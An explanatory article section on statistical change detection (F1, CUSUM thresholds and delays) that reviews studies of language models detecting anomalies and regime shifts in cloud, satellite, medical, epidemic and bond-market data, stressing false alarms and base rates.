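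The same arithmetic affects the F1 score, a common measure in tests of detectors. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real changes that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector above has an F1 of only 0.035. It would have an F1 of 0.92 on a test set where half of the windows contain a change, but a detector that raised an alarm in every window of that test set would get 0.67.

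### The cumulative-sum detector

The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. It adds up the evidence for a change, measured by the likelihood ratio from the urn experiments, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)))

Here p₀(xₜ) is the probability of the latest reading if nothing has changed, and p₁(xₜ) is its probability after the change. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b.

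Suppose the readings are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the change would raise the average to 1. The logarithm is then xₜ − 0.5. If the readings are 0.2, −0.7, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.9, S takes the values 0, 0, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.6. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long quiet spell doesn't build up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome.

The user can choose b from the false-alarm rate they want. Setting b to the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 readings before a false alarm. After the change, each reading adds, on average, half the square of the shift in standard deviations. Dividing b by that amount gives the approximate delay. In the table, each detector is designed for the shift in its column.

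| Average readings before a false alarm (at least) | Threshold b | Delay for a shift of 0.5 | Delay for a shift of 1 | Delay for a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 55 | 14 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 74 | 18 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 92 | 23 | 6 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about five readings to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion. For a given average time to a false alarm, no other detector has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

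The guarantee depends on knowing how the readings behave when nothing is wrong. If the noise is 50% larger than the user assumed, a threshold of 6.9 produces a false alarm about every 200 readings. Persistent readings can also make false alarms more frequent, because they wander away from the average for a while even when the process hasn't changed.

A language model that is given the readings and answers "yes" or "no" has no such setting. A user can still measure its false-alarm rate on quiet data, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent quiet windows, even if the model raised no alarms in any of them. The user would also have to repeat the measurement after changing the prompt or the model.

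### Explaining noise, and adapting at the wrong speed

A model that finds rules in random numbers, as models did in Ishikawa and colleagues' experiment, may also find faults in healthy equipment. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 215 recordings from a cloud-storage system, each covering 171 measurements. They had caused disk, server or software failures in 132 recordings and left the other 83 undisturbed. Four models reported a fault in nearly every recording, while the fifth, Grok, judged most recordings normal.

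The wording may have contributed, because the same questionnaire asked which measurement was affected, when the fault occurred, what type it was and how severe, which suggests that there was one. But the models still did badly when told that a fault was present, which improved their accuracy in identifying when it occurred by only about eight percentage points. The study also tested 18 conventional detectors but scored them on a different measure, so the results don't show how far behind the language models were.

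The speed of adaptation matters too. In the demand experiments, a forecaster corrected each forecast by a fraction α of the last error. If such a forecaster monitors a sensor that drifts by a tenth of a standard deviation per reading, the gap between forecast and reading settles at

0.1 / α

standard deviations. With an α of 0.1 the gap grows to a full standard deviation. With an α of 0.7 it stays at 0.14, so the noise hides it and the drift may continue unnoticed. A slow forecaster has the opposite problem. If engineers deliberately change a machine's settings, a forecaster with an α of 0.1 takes 22 readings to absorb 90% of the change, and it may keep raising alarms until then. A monitor with people's system neglect would also tend to raise too many alarms where readings are noisy and changes rare, and too few in the opposite case.

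Better forecasts don't necessarily make faults easier to detect. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* that a powerful model may forecast the anomaly itself, leaving no error to trigger an alarm. In their tests on data from a water-treatment plant, Chronos's forecast errors ranked an anomalous window above a normal one only about 27% of the time, much worse than guessing. This may be because a fault can hold a reading constant, which makes it easier to forecast. A network trained on the plant's normal data, with a score designed for detecting anomalies, ranked the windows correctly 81% of the time.

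### Satellite telemetry

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison. They simulated satellite sensors that froze, jumped or drifted, and tested DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 without training them on the data. The models either marked the abnormal readings directly or forecast the next readings, with large forecast errors counted as anomalies. The table gives average F1 scores for these methods and for two detectors trained on normal telemetry. The last row follows from half of the test readings being anomalous.

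| Detector | One series | Many series, fault in a backup sensor | Many series, fault in an active sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, marking directly | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3, marking directly | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3, forecasting | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3, forecasting | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| TFMAE (trained) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| GCAD (trained) | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
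| An alarm at every reading | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On single series, the forecasting method beat both trained detectors but was only slightly better than raising an alarm at every reading. On many series at once, the language models did worse than that baseline, while GCAD did very well. The researchers found that the language models flagged normal fluctuations in other sensors as faults. They also received at most 20 readings at a time in these tasks, compared with 30 for GCAD and up to 1,000 for the language models on single series.

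Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3 on a real gyroscope fault from July 2022. It raised an alarm promptly when the fault began, but it had already raised two false alarms, lasting 56 seconds in total, in the preceding 1,000 seconds. At that rate, it would raise about 170 false alarms a day. Adding a hand-picked example of normal telemetry to the prompt removed both false alarms. When the added example was instead the most similar stretch of normal data, the model raised a false alarm lasting more than four minutes. These results come from a single event, so they are better evidence that the model is sensitive to its prompt than that a particular prompt is best.

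### Patients and outbreaks

In medicine, a language model's usefulness seems to depend on whether it has text to work with. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-32B, which had no training on the task, with models trained on patient records. Given one patient who was about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and one who was not, Qwen3 gave the first a higher risk score 62% of the time, compared with 69% for random forests, a standard statistical method. For deaths in hospital, the figures were 86% for Qwen3 and 81% for random forests. But Qwen3, unlike the random forests, also received the latest radiology report where one existed, so its advantage in predicting deaths may have come from the reports.

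Qwen3's risk scores were also erratic. The study measured how fast the scores changed between readings taken within ten minutes of each other. For dangerously high potassium, this rate was 10.7 for Qwen3 and below 0.03 for every other model. An erratic score will keep crossing the alarm threshold. But stability alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that always gave every patient the same risk would be perfectly stable.

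*EpiGuard* (2026) describes an agent that forecasts infectious diseases and reports average improvements over the next-best methods of 10% on Chinese data and 14% on American data. In a case study of an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, the system used 12 weeks of case counts to forecast the next four. It predicted the rise before the official notice, while the other methods' forecasts stayed near the earlier level. A forecaster that extended every small rise would also have caught this outbreak. To tell early detection from extrapolation bias, we would need to know how often the system predicts outbreaks that don't happen.

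### Using a model to filter alarms

A language model could also review the alarms of a simpler detector. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refining Time Series Anomaly Detectors using Large Language Models* on 18 series, each with one known anomaly. Their detector compared each window with the most similar windows in normal data and raised 168 alarms, 39 of them correct. Llama models then compared a plot of the suspicious window with a plot of similar normal data, and usually also received a short description of what the series measured.

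| Reviewer | False alarms removed | Correct alarms kept | Series with the anomaly still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 26% | 85% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, no description | 58% | 67% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 48% | 85% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, no description | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The smaller model with the description probably offers the best of these trade-offs. It raised the share of alarms that were correct from 23% to about 33%, but lost the anomaly in two of the 18 series. Raising the original detector's threshold would also have removed false alarms, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the model did better.

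A filter of this quality would remove 48% of the 4,995 false alarms in the base-rate example and keep 85% of the 90 correct ones. This would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 1.8% to just under 3%, which is still too low to make the detector useful.

### Regime shifts in the Treasury market

Yi, Mehra and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data*, combined a language model with statistical tests to find regime shifts in the market for US government bonds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the minutes of consecutive Federal Reserve policy meetings from 2010 to 2024 and proposed a shift wherever it saw a major change in policy. A likelihood-ratio test then checked each proposal against 14 daily series, such as bond yields and inflation measures. It compared one statistical model fitted to the 90 days on both sides of the date with separate models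 for the days before and after:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood before + log-likelihood after − log-likelihood of the whole window)

Separate models always fit at least as well, so the researchers simulated 500 datasets without a shift to see how large LR gets by chance.

The system also worked in the other direction, with a conventional detector proposing dates from the data and Claude accepting those where the nearby minutes could plausibly explain a shift. The researchers judged all the methods against a list of 26 known shifts and counted a detection if it fell within 90 days of one.

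| Method | Shifts found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's proposals, after the test | 20 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Binary segmentation, data only | 17 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Bai–Perron, data only | 16 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| PELT, data only | 15 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| PCMCI, data only | 9 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Both directions, with PCMCI | 23 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Both directions, with PELT | 24 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The combined system found more shifts than the proposals from the minutes but also raised more false alarms, so its F1 was the same. A repeat with DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave similar results, with an F1 of 0.83 for the minutes alone.

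However, the likelihood-ratio test passed all 23 of Claude's proposals and all 27 of DeepSeek's. Every proposal may have been right, or the test may detect a shift at almost any date, since markets alternate between calm and volatile periods even without a change in policy. Running the test on randomly chosen dates would show which explanation is correct.

The list of known shifts also favours the minutes, because most of its entries are policy decisions, which the minutes record. GPT-5.5 proposed the list and the researchers checked it against official sources, but Claude had probably learned about the same famous decisions in training. A fair test would use events from after the model's training, as with backtests of forecasts.

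The 90-day tolerance is generous as well. More than 60% of days in the period lie within 90 days of a listed shift, so randomly chosen dates would have a precision not far below that of the data-only detectors. Claude's timing was much better than chance, with 18 of its 20 correct detections matching the listed date exactly. But the listed dates are those of the meetings, and the Federal Reserve publishes the minutes three weeks later, so a live system that relied on the minutes would report each shift three weeks after the decision.

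Yi and colleagues reviewed the seven false alarms of the combined system with PCMCI and concluded that all were early signals or smaller policy moves. That may be true, but in a market with constant news, someone looking for an explanation afterwards can find one for almost any date.

### Dividing the work

Bayes' rule suggests using a statistical detector to measure the evidence in the readings and a language model to read maintenance logs, which can change the prior. In the base-rate example, an alarm is 18 times as likely in a window with a change as in a quiet one (90% against 5%). With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the alarm is probably false. If a log shows that a part is near the end of its life, and this raises the prior to 1 in 20, the same alarm has a 49% chance of being right. The model's estimate of how much the log should change the prior may be poor, so the user should check it against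 past cases.

Language models can also help build the detector. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes models that write compact detection programs. Such a program doesn't change once it is written, so a user can measure its false-alarm rate on data without anomalies and set its threshold accordingly.

Explaining a change is a natural task for a language model, but the explanations need checking too. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) used a vote among ten statistical methods to locate changes in seven historical series. The vote found six of the seven known changes and raised four false alarms. Three language models then tried to explain the six changes it had correctly found, such as the fall in air travel after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and named the right cause in 10 of 18 attempts. GPT-4o was right in two of six,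 and Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 in four each.

Access to documents seemed to help. In an invented case about a company whose user numbers had jumped, the system found the cause when the files included the relevant memo, and otherwise said that the documents didn't explain the jump.

Lukassen and colleagues scored explanations only for real changes, so their results don't show how the models would have responded to the four false alarms. A user can test this by mixing quiet windows in with the real alarms and counting how often the model gives a cause for them. If it does so nearly as often as for real changes, a convincing explanation is no reason to believe the alarm.
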